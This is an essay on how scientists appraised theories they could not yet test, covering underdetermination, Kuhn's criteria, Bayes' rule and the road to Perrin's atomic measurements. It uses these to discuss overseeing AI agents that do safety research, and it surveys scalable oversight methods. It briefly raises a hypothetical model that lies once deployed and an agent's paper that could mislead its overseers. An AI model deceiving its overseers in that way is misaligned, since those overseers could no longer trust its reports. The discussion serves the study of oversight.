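# How scientific communities judged theories they could not yet test, and what this teaches about overseeing AI research

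## What is it to judge a theory before it can be tested?

Scientists often have to take a position on a theory years or decades before anyone can test it decisively. A decisive test is an observation or proof that leads nearly all competent judges to accept or reject a claim. Until such a test is available, researchers must choose what to believe and what to work on, and funders must choose what to pay for. They use appraisal criteria, which are features of a theory, its evidence or its source that guide their judgment in the meantime. Historians have studied in detail how scientists judged theories of atoms, continental drift and early quantum theory in this way. People who oversee AI systems that do research now face a similar task, and some of the claims they must judge concern the safety of AI itself.

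Suppose a company has AI agents doing safety research, and one hands in a paper arguing that a certain training method will keep the company's next, more capable model honest. The paper reports that the method worked on smaller models, that those models did well on honesty evaluations, and that probes of their internal workings found nothing suspicious. The overseer, the person or group that must decide whether to rely on the claim, cannot safely test it directly, because that would mean putting the new model where a lie could do serious damage and waiting to see whether it lies. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute paper on how automated safety research could mislead even without sabotage, explains that researchers cannot directly measure whether a sufficiently advanced AI is aligned, meaning that it acts as its developers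 intend. They study proxies instead, and somebody has to judge how much the proxies reveal. Even if every experiment in the agent's paper is sound, the overseer still does not know whether the small models' good behaviour under test will carry over to a larger model outside testing.

### Four kinds of unverifiable claim

People call a claim unverifiable for different reasons. Sometimes the test is not available yet, because the instrument does not exist or the data have not come in. In the third century BC, Aristarchus proposed that the Earth travels round the Sun. If it does, the nearer stars should appear to shift slightly against the farther ones over a year, but no one could see them shift. The stars were too far away for the instruments of the time, and astronomers first measured the effect in 1838. Astronomers had accepted heliocentrism long before then, as the host points out in Dwarkesh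 Podcast's *Michael Nielsen*, an interview with a physicist who writes on how science works.

The honesty claim, by contrast, can be tested only at unacceptable risk. The test is easy to describe and, once the model exists, easy to run, but failing it would mean causing the harm that the method was meant to prevent.

A claim may also be too long or too difficult for the judge to check. This depends on who is judging, since a specialist may need only an afternoon to check a proof that the official who has to act on it cannot understand. Bowkis and colleagues think the safety arguments for a superhuman AI might rest on concepts that no human can follow, in which case even specialists could not check them.

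Finally, some claims are untestable in principle. Newton believed that the universe as a whole is at absolute rest. His mechanics gives the same predictions if the whole universe is moving at a constant speed in some direction, so no observation could favour either version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives this as the classic case of two theories with identical observable consequences.

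The historical cases are mostly claims that could not yet be tested, whereas the AI cases are mostly claims that are too dangerous to test or too hard for the judge to check. The agent's paper could easily be both. Geologists who misjudged continental drift lost years of work, but evidence eventually showed that they were wrong, and historians can now use it to tell who judged well. An overseer cannot rely on later evidence in the same way, because if the honesty claim is false, the correction may come only after the company has released the model.

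### Underdetermination and Duhem's point

Even when scientists can test a theory, the result rarely settles what they should believe. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence is compatible with more than one conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a shopping bill. If you know only that someone spent ten dollars on apples at one dollar each and oranges at two dollars each, you can rule out six oranges, but you cannot tell whether they bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples.

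Even a failed prediction is usually not clear-cut evidence against a hypothesis, as the French physicist Pierre Duhem explained in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a chapter from the early twentieth century. A hypothesis on its own predicts almost nothing. To predict an instrument reading, the physicist has to add auxiliary assumptions about how the instrument works, what else is acting on the system and which other laws hold. If the prediction fails, the physicist can logically conclude that at least one of these assumptions or the hypothesis itself is false, but not which.

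Duhem's main example was Foucault's measurement of the speed of light in air and water. Newton had taken light to be a stream of tiny projectiles, and his system implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Foucault found the reverse, and many took this as the end of the projectile theory. Duhem objected that the result refuted the projectile theory only in combination with everything else Newton and his followers had assumed, for instance about the forces that matter exerts on the projectiles. He argued that physicists could have built a different projectile theory to fit Foucault's result if they had wanted to. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer where an illness lies from symptoms in the whole body, whereas a watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel.

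Two episodes from astronomy show that this is a practical difficulty as well as a logical one, because the same form of reasoning succeeded in one and failed in the other. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, and astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun. Vulcan did not exist. The fault lay in Newton's theory, and the anomaly remained until Einstein's general relativity accounted for it.

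Retrospective accounts tend to make this look simpler than it was. Bowkis and colleagues, for example, say that the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and special relativity forced physicists to abandon the ether, the medium they thought carried light waves. Nielsen's account in the Dwarkesh Podcast is messier and more convincing. He says that the experiment ruled out only some theories of the ether, that leading physicists then began developing others, and that Michelson himself believed in the ether until he died.

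Even if Foucault had refuted the projectile theory, that would not have proved its rival, the wave theory, because light might be neither a swarm of projectiles nor a vibration in a medium. Duhem raised this possibility, and quantum theory later described light in a way that neither side had considered. A rival that fits the evidence equally well but that nobody has thought of is called an unconceived alternative, and no experiment that tests only the known theories can rule it out.

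The philosopher W. V. O. Quine held that one can keep any belief "come what may" by changing enough of the others. In *Demystifying Underdetermination*, Laudan attacked the sweeping conclusions that people drew from such claims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his central complaint was that they treat every logically possible response to the evidence as equally reasonable. A scientist can always rescue a favourite theory by declaring the instruments faulty, but she may not have good grounds to do so. The encyclopedia adds that Quine would not be much troubled by this, since he thought the principles of good reasoning were themselves open to revision. Laudan's point is still the more useful one for someone who has to make a decision, because logic and data leave several options open and the decision-maker has to explain what makes some of them more reasonable than others.

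### Kuhn's five criteria

The best-known list of such considerations comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Critics had accused him of reducing theory choice to mob psychology, and he answered them in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977) by naming five characteristics of a good theory. It should be accurate, with consequences that agree with existing experiments and observations. It should be consistent, both internally and with other accepted theories. It should have broad scope, with consequences well beyond what it was designed to explain. It should be simple, bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise look unconnected. And it should be fruitful, revealing new phenomena or unnoticed relations between known ones.

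Kuhn thought these criteria were indispensable but did not settle disputes. Each is imprecise, and they often conflict. He considered accuracy the most nearly decisive of the five, yet chemists could reasonably disagree about which of two theories of combustion was more accurate. The oxygen theory accounted for the weights of substances before and after a reaction. The older phlogiston theory, which held that burning bodies give off a special substance, had hardly attempted this, but it could explain why metals are much more alike than their ores. To judge which theory was more accurate, a chemist first had to decide which of these facts mattered more.

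The choice between Ptolemy and Copernicus was harder still. Copernicus's system was no more accurate until Kepler reworked it, more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Ptolemy's was more consistent with the accepted explanations of how stones fall and how water pumps work, which assumed a stationary Earth. Copernicus's system was simpler in only one sense. Calculating a planet's position took about as much labour in either system, but to explain the broad pattern of the motions, such as the planets' periodic reversals of direction, Copernicus needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy two. Kepler and Galileo cared a great deal about this simpler explanation, but an astronomer whose job was to compute positions had little reason to.

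Kuhn's examples show that two scientists can share all five criteria, apply them competently and still disagree. They don't show how often theories that score well go on to pass their decisive tests, which has to be measured. Kuhn also remarks that if nobody had found reasons other than accuracy to choose Copernicus's Sun-centred system, nobody would have made the improvements that eventually made it more accurate. This goes beyond his list of criteria, because it means somebody had to work on the theory before it had earned belief.

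### Acceptance and pursuit

In 1977 Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it, a distinction that Dunja Šešelja explains and develops in *Epistemic Evaluation in the Context of Pursuit and in the Argumentative Approach*. To accept a theory is to treat it as true, or at least as reliable enough to act on. To pursue it is to work on it because it looks promising, with no commitment to its truth. In Laudan's example, Galileo's physics at first solved fewer important problems than Aristotle's and had more conceptual difficulties, so there was good reason to keep accepting Aristotle's. But Galileo soon solved several problems that the other traditions had failed to solve. That was a reason to work on his physics, so we need not call later seventeenth-century scientists rash to explain why they took him seriously.

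Laudan went on to propose that it is always rational to pursue the research tradition with the highest rate of progress. Šešelja objects that only one tradition at a time can meet this standard, while a scientific community may do well to keep several going. The objection seems right. Pursuing one theory does not require abandoning another, and a field that has pursued only the leading theory has no alternative to turn to if that theory fails.

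Pursuing a theory and accepting it also call for different evidence. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, treat pursuit as a kind of investment, which means weighing what a line of work might yield against the time and resources it will take. On their view, simplicity or unifying power may be a good reason to investigate a theory further even when it is too little to justify accepting it. Analogies and rules of thumb are also legitimate reasons for pursuit, though they are weak grounds for belief. The overseer in the opening case can use the same distinction. Funding another month of experiments on the training method is pursuit, and an elegant argument may be enough to justify it. Releasing the new model on the strength of the paper is acceptance. The distinction is less clear than it was for Galileo, however, because some experiments require building the very model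 that people are worried about.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives a way to say how far a piece of evidence that falls short of a decisive test should move a judge. The version in terms of odds, which *Introduction to Bayes' rule* presents, is the easiest to use:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability that the theory is true divided by the probability that it is false, before the evidence comes in. The posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the theory is true than if it is false.

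In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, the philosopher Wesley Salmon gives an everyday example. A factory makes 5,000 can openers a day on a new machine and 1,000 on an old one. One per cent of the new machine's output is defective, and three per cent of the old machine's. You pick a can opener at random, find it defective, and want to know how likely it is that the new machine made it. The prior odds are 5 to 1 in favour. A defect is a third as probable from the new machine as from the old, so the likelihood ratio is 1/3. Multiplying the two gives odds of 5 to 3, or a probability of about 63 per cent. The defect lowers the probability that the can opener came from the new machine, but the new machine is still the more likely source.

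An inspector who believes that both machines make equal numbers would judge the same can opener differently. She starts from odds of 1 to 1, ends at 1 to 3, and puts the probability at 25 per cent. Both people have followed the rule correctly. Salmon used the rule to explain how Kuhn's scientists could disagree and all be rational. They start from different priors, which reflect their trained sense of what kind of hypothesis tends to succeed. The factory's records would settle the inspector's dispute, but a new theory has no such records, and Salmon admits that a prior can just as well reflect a hangover or a dislike of the theory's author.

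The likelihood ratio is hard to calculate because it depends on how probable the evidence would be if the theory were false, and a theory can be false in ways that nobody has imagined. Salmon notes that in the nineteenth-century dispute over light, the candidates were particles, waves and a "catchall" hypothesis that both were wrong. No one can calculate what the catchall predicts. Comparing particles with waves directly avoids this problem, but it shows only which of the two is the better candidate. For the agent's paper, it is hard to estimate the chance that an equally persuasive paper would have reached the overseer if the training method did not work. If that chance is high, the ratio is close to 1 and the paper should hardly change anyone's mind.

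### Scalable oversight

AI researchers have proposed methods, which they call scalable oversight, to help people judge AI work they could not judge unaided. Most of these methods split a question that is too hard for the judge into easier parts, have people settle the parts, often with help from other AI systems, and use those answers to settle the original question. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other, and the judge may need to examine only the single step that decides the dispute. In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions with the help of copies of an AI, and developers then train a new model to match the assisted person's answers. In recursive reward modelling, people train AI assistants on easier tasks and then use them to help evaluate harder ones.

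Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the existing versions are enough for research that depends on judgement. Experts will disagree about some of the parts, such as how much an experiment on a small, artificially flawed model reveals about the next large one. Splitting the question helps if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, and whether that holds for safety research is still an open question. Combining the answers is also a problem, because several results may depend on the same mistaken assumption. In Duhem's terms, these methods resemble the work of a watchmaker, who can examine each piece separately. They suit a chain of deductions, which can be checked link by link, better than a safety claim that draws on dozens of experiments that share assumptions.

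## How did scientists judge atoms before Perrin's experiments?

For most of the nineteenth century, chemists and physicists used the idea of atoms although nobody could count or weigh them. John Dalton published his atomic theory in 1808. A hundred years later, the French physicist Jean Perrin convinced nearly everyone that atoms existed with his experiments on the jittering of microscopic grains in water. In between, the evidence for atoms grew steadily in chemistry and unevenly in physics, and able scientists who knew it equally well drew opposite conclusions.

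### Dalton's atoms and the formula of water

Dalton started from the weights in which substances combine. A compound always contains its elements in the same proportions by weight. When two elements form more than one compound, the weights of one that combine with a fixed weight of the other form whole-number ratios. Such ratios would arise if elements combined in countable units, and Dalton proposed that each element consists of identical atoms, which join in small groups to form compounds.

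The proposal left both chemical formulas and atomic weights open. In water, for example, 8 grams of oxygen combine with every gram of hydrogen, in modern figures. An oxygen atom therefore weighs 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom if a particle of water contains one atom of each (HO), but 16 times as much if it contains two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom (H2O). The philosopher van Fraassen (2008) explains in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers* that any two of the combining proportions, the formulas and the atomic weights determine the third, but that chemists could measure only the proportions.

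Dalton chose HO as the formula for water because he believed that atoms of the same element repel each other, so a group should be more stable the fewer of them it contains (Needham, 2004, *When did atoms begin to do any explanatory work in chemistry?*). Finding more compounds did not settle the formula. Hydrogen peroxide, discovered in 1818, has twice as much oxygen per gram of hydrogen as water. A chemist could write water as HO and peroxide as HO2, or water as H2O and peroxide as HO, and both pairs fit the measured weights. The English chemist William Wollaston had complained in 1814 that such choices were "purely theoretical".

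Amedeo Avogadro had offered a solution in 1811 by proposing that equal volumes of all gases, at the same temperature and pressure, contain equal numbers of molecules. Two volumes of hydrogen and one of oxygen make two volumes of steam, so each steam molecule must contain half an oxygen molecule, which means that oxygen molecules can split. The simplest reading is that oxygen and hydrogen molecules are pairs of atoms and water is H2O. But Dalton held that identical atoms repel each other, which ruled out such pairs. In 1819 Pierre Dulong and Alexis Petit added another way to find atomic weights by proposing that atoms of all solid elements take the same amount of heat to warm by one degree.

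The routes then appeared to give conflicting atomic weights. The French chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas measured the densities of vapours in order to apply Avogadro's hypothesis to more elements. His results made mercury atoms half as heavy as other evidence indicated, and sulphur atoms three times as heavy. By 1836 Dumas wanted to "erase the word 'atom' from science" because it went beyond experiment. Van Fraassen shows that Dumas was responding to a failed measurement, although philosophers often quote the remark as prejudice against invisible things. Dumas had set out to improve the atomic theory, but his results seemed to show that nobody could assign its atoms consistent weights.

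### Cannizzaro's repair and the counting of isomers

The Italian chemist Stanislao Cannizzaro found the mistake in 1858. Dumas had assumed that the molecules of every gaseous element contain the same number of atoms. Cannizzaro assumed nothing about this. He used Avogadro's hypothesis to find the molecular weights of many gases from their densities, and chemical analysis to find how much of each molecular weight was due to a particular element. For oxygen the results, in rounded modern figures, look like this:

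| Gas | Molecular weight (hydrogen gas = 2) | Part due to oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Steam | 18 | 16 |
| Carbon monoxide | 28 | 16 |
| Carbon dioxide | 44 | 32 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 64 | 32 |
| Oxygen | 32 | 32 |

The weight of oxygen in a molecule is always a multiple of 16, never 8. An oxygen atom therefore weighs 16, and water is H2O. The method gives only an upper limit, since someone might discover a gas with 8 units of oxygen in its molecule, but each new compound that didn't fit that description made this less likely. Mercury's molecules are single atoms, and with that correction the atomic weight calculated from its vapour density agreed with the value from Dulong and Petit's rule. Cannizzaro presented the scheme at a congress in Karlsruhe in 1860, and over the following decades most chemists adopted it.

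Chemists also had to explain isomers, which are different substances with the same composition. If a molecule is an arrangement of atoms, the number of isomers should equal the number of possible arrangements. August Kekulé proposed in 1865 that the six carbon atoms of benzene form a ring, each with one hydrogen atom attached. If bromine replaces two of the hydrogens, the bromines can be neighbours, one place apart or opposite each other, so there should be three dibromobenzenes, and chemists found three. In 1874 Wilhelm Körner worked out which was which by counting the products formed when a third bromine is added. There should be two products if the first two bromines are neighbours, three if they are one place apart and one if they are opposite, and the three substances gave these numbers.

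Counts like these are strong evidence that something in the molecule has an arrangement, but they do not show how big or heavy the parts are. A cautious chemist could treat the ring as a code for predicting reactions, and many did. When Humphry Davy awarded Dalton a medal in 1826, he praised Dalton's laws of proportion but not his atoms. He commended Wollaston's table of equivalents, the weights in which substances replace one another, for separating the practical part of the doctrine from the hypothetical. Kekulé himself wrote in 1867 that he found atoms indispensable as a chemist, but that whether they really existed was a question for metaphysics.

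Chemists who used atoms only for bookkeeping wrote the same formulas and did much the same experiments as chemists who believed in them, so it is hard to say when chemistry accepted atoms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism from the 17th to the 20th Century* describes it as beyond dispute by 1900 that compounds owe their properties to an atomic structure. Needham thinks that atoms had explained very little in chemistry by then, because nobody could say what held them together. These judgements are compatible because structural formulas had an excellent record of prediction, but chemists had no theory of why they worked.

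### The kinetic theory's success and its failure

Physicists came to molecules through heat. According to the kinetic theory of gases, a gas consists of molecules flying about and colliding, its pressure comes from their impacts on the walls, and its temperature is proportional to their average energy of motion. In 1860 James Clerk Maxwell used the theory to calculate a gas's viscosity, the internal friction that slows one layer as it slides past another:

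viscosity ≈ 1/3 × density × mean molecular speed × mean free path

The mean free path is the average distance a molecule travels between collisions. If the pressure of a gas falls by half at constant temperature, the density also falls by half, but each molecule travels twice as far before it hits another. These changes cancel, so the theory predicts that the viscosity stays the same. Maxwell found this startling, since one would expect thin air to slow a moving object less than dense air does, and the only experiment he knew of seemed to contradict it. He and his wife Katherine then measured how quickly air damped the swing of glass discs, and in 1866 he reported that the viscosity was constant from about one sixtieth of atmospheric pressure up to full pressure. The prediction was implausible, and it was also novel, meaning that the result had not been used to build the theory.

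The theory failed badly on specific heats. A gas needs more heat to warm by one degree when it is free to expand than when its volume is fixed, because some of the heat goes into pushing back the surroundings. The theory spreads a molecule's energy equally over its degrees of freedom, the independent ways in which it can move, and for n of them it gives

specific heat at constant pressure / specific heat at constant volume = (n + 2) / n

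Molecules that can only move from place to place have three degrees of freedom, which gives a ratio of specific heats of 1.67. If they can also rotate about three axes, they have six, which gives 1.33, and vibration lowers the ratio further. The measured value for hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen was about 1.4. In 1860 Maxwell wrote that this discrepancy "overturns the whole hypothesis", and fifteen years later he still called it the greatest difficulty the molecular theory had met.

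Five degrees of freedom would give a specific heat ratio of exactly 1.4. In 1876 Ludwig Boltzmann proposed that two-atom molecules are rigid dumbbells that cannot spin about their long axis. But the light that gases emit suggested that molecules vibrate, and his critics saw no mechanical reason to leave the vibrations out. In the same year August Kundt and Emil Warburg measured the ratio for mercury vapour, whose molecules are single atoms on Cannizzaro's scheme, and found 1.67. This matched the theory's prediction for the simplest molecules, but the theory gave the wrong ratio for most others. Van Fraassen also notes that calculations of the mean free path from different measurements did not agree.

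Duhem's point about failed predictions applies here. The wrong ratio showed that physicists were mistaken about molecules, the mechanics they applied to them, or the equal sharing of energy, but it didn't show which. The mechanics turned out to be wrong, and quantum theory corrected it, but nobody could have known that in 1875. A physicist who rejected molecules because of the specific heats would have been following the evidence as carefully as Maxwell, who kept them.

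### What Maxwell, Ostwald, Mach and Duhem demanded

In an 1859 letter, Maxwell called his work on gases an exercise in mechanics and asked whether anyone had already refuted the theory. By 1875 he believed in molecules and thought he was justified, though he admitted that he had no experimental proof. *What to Do If You Want to Defend a Theory You Cannot Prove* (Achinstein, 2010) reconstructs the standard Maxwell was using. He wanted a theory to explain the known facts, but because a rival might explain them just as well, he also wanted independent reasons to believe its basic assumptions. He also expected the theory to be worked out in detail and its unsolved problems to be stated openly.

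Maxwell had an independent reason for believing in molecules. Experiments had shown that heat is a form of energy. He argued that it could not be energy of position, because a hot body radiates heat no matter what other bodies are nearby, so it had to be energy of motion. Since a hot body can sit still, the motion had to belong to parts of it too small to see. The argument has a gap, because it assumes that energy of motion needs moving bodies.

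The German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald denied this. In the 1890s he defended energetics, a programme that made energy the basic stuff of nature and did without atoms. According to Achinstein, his main complaint was that nobody had found a reliable way to measure any property of an individual atom or molecule. He regarded such a measurement as necessary and sufficient to prove that an unobserved thing exists. Van Fraassen points out that energetics had unobservable quantities of its own, and that both sides faced the same challenge of connecting theirs with experiments. Ostwald was therefore not refusing to believe in everything that cannot be seen.

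Ostwald had said what evidence would change his mind about atoms, and in 1908 such evidence persuaded him that they exist. He gives two reasons for his conversion in *Outlines of General Chemistry* (Ostwald, 1912): J. J. Thomson had isolated and counted electrically charged gas particles, and Perrin and others had shown that the motion of suspended grains agrees with the kinetic theory. His opinion of the old chemical arguments for atoms had not changed. He still made little use of atoms in the part of the book on combining weights, where he thought them "merely a convenient mode of representation", and developed the theory in the later chapters that contained the new evidence.

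Ernst Mach, an Austrian physicist and philosopher, set a much stricter standard. He held that scientific concepts are economical summaries of what we observe. Atoms might be useful for a time, as a mathematical device is, but he did not think this was a reason to believe they existed. In 1910, after Perrin's main results, Mach replied to criticism from Max Planck that if physicists had to believe in atoms, he would rather not be counted as a physicist. This reply casts doubt on Einstein's later recollection that the work on Brownian motion had convinced Mach as well as Ostwald.

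Duhem never accepted atoms, as Achinstein (2007) notes in *Atom's Empirical Eve*. He wanted an explanation of chemical combination, and Needham argues that Dalton's atoms did not supply one. To say that hydrogen and oxygen combine in fixed proportions because their atoms do is to repeat the fact on a smaller scale. Duhem also had an alternative. At constant temperature and pressure, a reaction can proceed on its own if it lowers a quantity now called the Gibbs free energy, whose change is

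ΔG = ΔH − TΔS

where ΔH is the heat absorbed, T the absolute temperature and ΔS the change in entropy. The formula explained why some reactions proceed even though they absorb heat, which the previous theory of reactions had ruled out, and it made no mention of atoms.

Needham considers Duhem's position somewhat extreme but not unreasonable. That seems fair if the position is taken as a judgement on Dalton's chemistry, but Duhem's demand was too strict as a test of whether atoms exist. Physicists could not explain how atoms bond until the quantum mechanics of the mid-1920s, well over a decade after they had compelling evidence that atoms exist. Ostwald's criterion served him better because an experiment could meet it before anyone had the full theory.

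### Einstein's formula for Brownian motion

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown looked through a microscope at tiny particles in water and saw them jiggle constantly. He showed that they were not alive. Several people later suggested that molecules of the liquid were striking them from all sides, but few physicists paid attention until Louis-Georges Gouy tested the other explanations in 1888. According to Perrin's *Mouvement brownien et réalité moléculaire* (1909), Gouy found that the motion continued at night in a country cellar, so traffic was not shaking the liquid. Neighbouring particles moved independently, so currents were not carrying them along. Cutting the light a thousandfold made no difference. Nobody could think of another cause, and the philosopher Richard Dawid partly credits this lack of alternatives for the acceptance of atoms.

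Gouy's argument was qualitative, and the obvious quantitative test, measuring a grain's speed, did not work. If molecules drive a grain, it should have the same average kinetic energy as a molecule, which for a grain one micrometre across means a speed of four or five millimetres a second. Observers measured much lower speeds because the grain changes direction too often for anyone to follow its path. A straight line between two observed positions leaves out these turns, so the calculated speed depends on the time between observations.

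Einstein avoided the problem in 1905 by calculating how far a grain gets in a given time, whatever path it takes. He began with a cloud of grains spreading through a liquid. If the grains share the molecules' energy, they push outwards as a thin gas would, while the liquid's friction holds them back. Comparing the two gives the rate of spreading, called the diffusion coefficient:

D = RT / (6πηaN)

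Here R is the gas constant, T the absolute temperature, η the liquid's viscosity and a the grain's radius. N is Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of any substance, such as 18 grams of water. Einstein then showed that for random motion the average squared displacement along one axis in a time t is 2Dt. Together these give

mean square displacement = (RT / N) × t / (3πηa)

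A grain of radius 0.5 micrometres in water at 290 K typically moves about 5 micrometres along any one axis in half a minute. The water's viscosity is about 0.00108 pascal-seconds, so 3πηa is 5.1 × 10⁻⁹ kilograms per second. With the modern value of N, 6.02 × 10²³, RT/N is 4.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Dividing RT/N by 3πηa and multiplying by 30 seconds gives a mean square displacement of 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ square metres, and the square root of that is 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ metres. In two minutes the grain typically moves only twice as far, because many of its steps cancel out.

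Everything in the formula except N can be measured with ordinary laboratory equipment, so an experimenter can measure the displacement and calculate N. The displacement also depends on matter being made of separate molecules. If there were a hundred times as many molecules, each a hundredth as heavy, the grain would move only half a micrometre, and if matter were continuous, N would be infinite and the grain would stay still. Einstein was not certain in 1905 that the motion he had calculated was the one Brown had seen, but he wrote that a failed prediction would be a weighty argument against the molecular theory of heat.

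### Perrin's measurements

Perrin began with a method that did not need Einstein's formula. Air gets thinner with height because gravity pulls its molecules down while their motion spreads them out. Perrin reasoned that grains in water should thin out in the same way, but over a far shorter distance because each grain is enormously heavier than a molecule. He had to assume that a grain has the same average energy as a molecule, and he admitted that nobody could assert this without hesitation.

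For the experiment, Perrin needed grains of equal size, which he made from gamboge, a plant resin, by repeatedly spinning emulsions in a centrifuge to separate the sizes. He measured the grains' density and radius, then counted them through a microscope at different depths. In one series, with grains about 0.2 micrometres in radius, he found 100, 47, 23 and 12 grains at heights 30 micrometres apart. The number roughly halved at each step, whereas the density of the atmosphere halves over a climb of five to six kilometres. From the rate at which the number of grains fell with height and the weight of a grain in water, he calculated that N was 7.05 × 10²³.

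He and his colleagues then tested Einstein's theory by marking the positions of individual grains at regular intervals. The displacements gave 7.15 × 10²³, and the rotation of larger grains gave 6.5 × 10²³. In his 1909 memoir Perrin set these results beside values from other parts of physics, and Perrin (1916), in *Atoms*, published an updated list:

| Phenomenon | N in 1909 (× 10²³) | N in 1916 (× 10²³) |
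|---|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 6 | 6.2 |
| Thinning of grains with height | 7.05 | 6.83 |
| Displacement of grains | 7.15 | 6.88 |
| Rotation of grains | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Diffusion | 4 to 9 (dissolved substances) | 6.9 (grains) |
| Mobility of ions in water | 6 to 15 | not listed |
| Blue of the sky | 3 to 15 | 6.0 (marked as doubtful) |
| Light scattered by a fluid near its critical point | not listed | 7.5 |
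| Radiation from hot bodies | 6 to 8 | 6.4 |
| Charged droplets or dust in a gas | 6 to 9; 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Charge of alpha particles | 6.2 | 6.25 |
| Helium produced by radioactivity | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| Decay rate of radium | 7.05 | 7.1 |
| Energy of alpha particles | not listed | 6.0 |

Some of these methods have little in common with watching grains in water. The helium method, for example, uses no resin grains, no measurement of viscosity and no assumption about how grains share energy with molecules. Radium gives off alpha particles, which are charged helium atoms. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger counted them one by one from the jerks of an electrometer needle, and found that a gram of radium emits 3.4 × 10¹⁰ every second, or about 1.07 × 10¹⁸ in a year. The helium they form in a year fills 39 cubic millimetres. The standard quantity of a gas fills 22,400 cubic centimetres, so it must contain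 about 6.2 × 10²³ atoms.

Perrin concluded that agreement between such different phenomena gave the existence of molecules "a probability bordering on certainty". His argument relies on concordance, which is agreement between lines of evidence that rest on different assumptions. In terms of Bayes' rule, close agreement is evidence for molecules because we would expect it if N counts real things. If there are no molecules, N is just an adjustable constant in a dozen unrelated equations, with no obvious reason to take the same value in all of them.

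A rough calculation shows how much depends on the methods being independent. Suppose that, if molecules did not exist, each method could have given any value across a thousandfold range, with every factor of ten equally likely. The chance that a particular method would give a value within about 25 per cent of the first is then roughly 1 in 15, and the chance that four further independent methods would all do so is about 1 in 50,000. The thousandfold range is arbitrary, but any wide range gives a very small chance. If the four methods share an assumption that forces them to agree with each other, however, they count as little more than one method, and the chance is again about 1 in 15.

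Perrin's 13 values from 1916 are not all independent. The radioactive estimates from charge, decay rate and energy are all proportional to the same count of alpha particles from radium, so a 10 per cent error in the count would shift all three by 10 per cent in the same direction. The helium estimate rests partly on that count and partly on a separate one that Marie Curie and André Debierne made with polonium. The four estimates from grains are all 8 to 15 per cent above the modern value, so they may also share an error, perhaps in the size of the grains. That still leaves at least five separate groups: gas viscosity, grains in liquids, radiation from hot bodies, charged droplets and radioactivity. The groups agree, and a single mistake would not easily explain the agreement. The safety paper in the opening case also offers several lines of evidence, but they all come from the same small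 models.

Perrin knew that physicists might unconsciously steer their results towards an expected value. He pointed out that one calculation of N from helium had appeared only after he had published his own results, and that the two had therefore not influenced each other.

### Did Perrin prove that atoms exist?

Van Fraassen thinks that Perrin completed a long effort to make the hidden quantities in atomic theory measurable, and that philosophers have misread this achievement. Many procedures count as measurements only if one already accepts a theory. A physicist can find the ratio of two masses by hanging them over a pulley and timing their acceleration, but the calculation uses Newton's laws, and someone who rejects those laws need not agree that it measures anything. Scientists nevertheless require that every important quantity in a theory be measurable in this way, and that different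 ways of measuring it give the same result. Atomic theory failed to meet that requirement for a century, during which Avogadro, Dulong and Petit, Maxwell and others kept adding hypotheses that tied its quantities more tightly to experiment.

Van Fraassen adds that Perrin assumed from the start that molecules exist and treated them as hard elastic balls, which physicists already knew could not be quite right. Van Fraassen therefore finds it strange to see the experiments as evidence that molecules are real. He says they put to rest the idea that physics might do better with a theory without atoms.

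Much of this is right as history, and it explains Dumas's outburst and Ostwald's conversion better than the story that scientists refused to believe in invisible things. But the agreement can still be good evidence for molecules. Van Fraassen himself says that Perrin's results could have clashed, since nature determines the outcome of a measurement, and Dumas's results had clashed. If the results could easily have disagreed, and probably would have if molecules did not exist, then their agreement is a good reason to believe in molecules. Each method relies on theory, but the methods rely on different parts of it, so the agreement would be misleading only if those parts were all wrong in ways that happened to produce the same number.

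In *On the question of realism*, Maddy (2020) defends the usual view, against van Fraassen, that atoms were already part of the best available theory before Perrin's experiments but were not fully confirmed until afterwards. Some scientists of the time doubted that anyone could know about unobservable things and regarded atoms as a useful fiction. Maddy thinks this doubt arose within science and that experiments removed it.

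Perrin's evidence was very strong against the rivals that scientists had actually proposed. Van Fraassen can still reply that the results would have been the same if there were no molecules and everything observable merely behaved as if there were. This hypothesis and the molecular one have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so no experiment can decide between them, just as none could reveal whether Newton's universe was at rest. But Ostwald had not defended the as-if hypothesis in the 1890s, and it would make no difference to anyone deciding which experiments to run or which predictions to trust.

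Perrin also considered doing without molecules. Eliminating N from the 13 equations that contain it leaves 12 relations between observable quantities. One of them predicts how fast grains spread in water from the brightness of a furnace. Duhem could have accepted all 12. Perrin answered that nobody would have found these relations without the idea of molecules, and that discarding it afterwards would be like cutting the roots of a growing plant. This is a good reason to keep working with molecules, but an idea can lead to discoveries and still be false. The agreement between the values of N is the better reason to believe that molecules exist.

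The agreement gave the number of molecules, and from that their masses, but it did not support everything that atomists had said about atoms. It did not show that molecules were hard balls or settle what atoms were made of. Physicists had considered ideas as different as points of force and vortex rings in the ether. Perrin himself wrote that atoms were no longer the eternal, indivisible units of the original theory. The agreement also left the problem of specific heats unsolved, and this was still a main topic in 1911, when Perrin presented his results to Europe's leading physicists at the first Solvay Conference. By then most of them accepted that molecules existed, although they still had no mechanics that described molecules correctly.

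## Was the rejection of continental drift reasonable?

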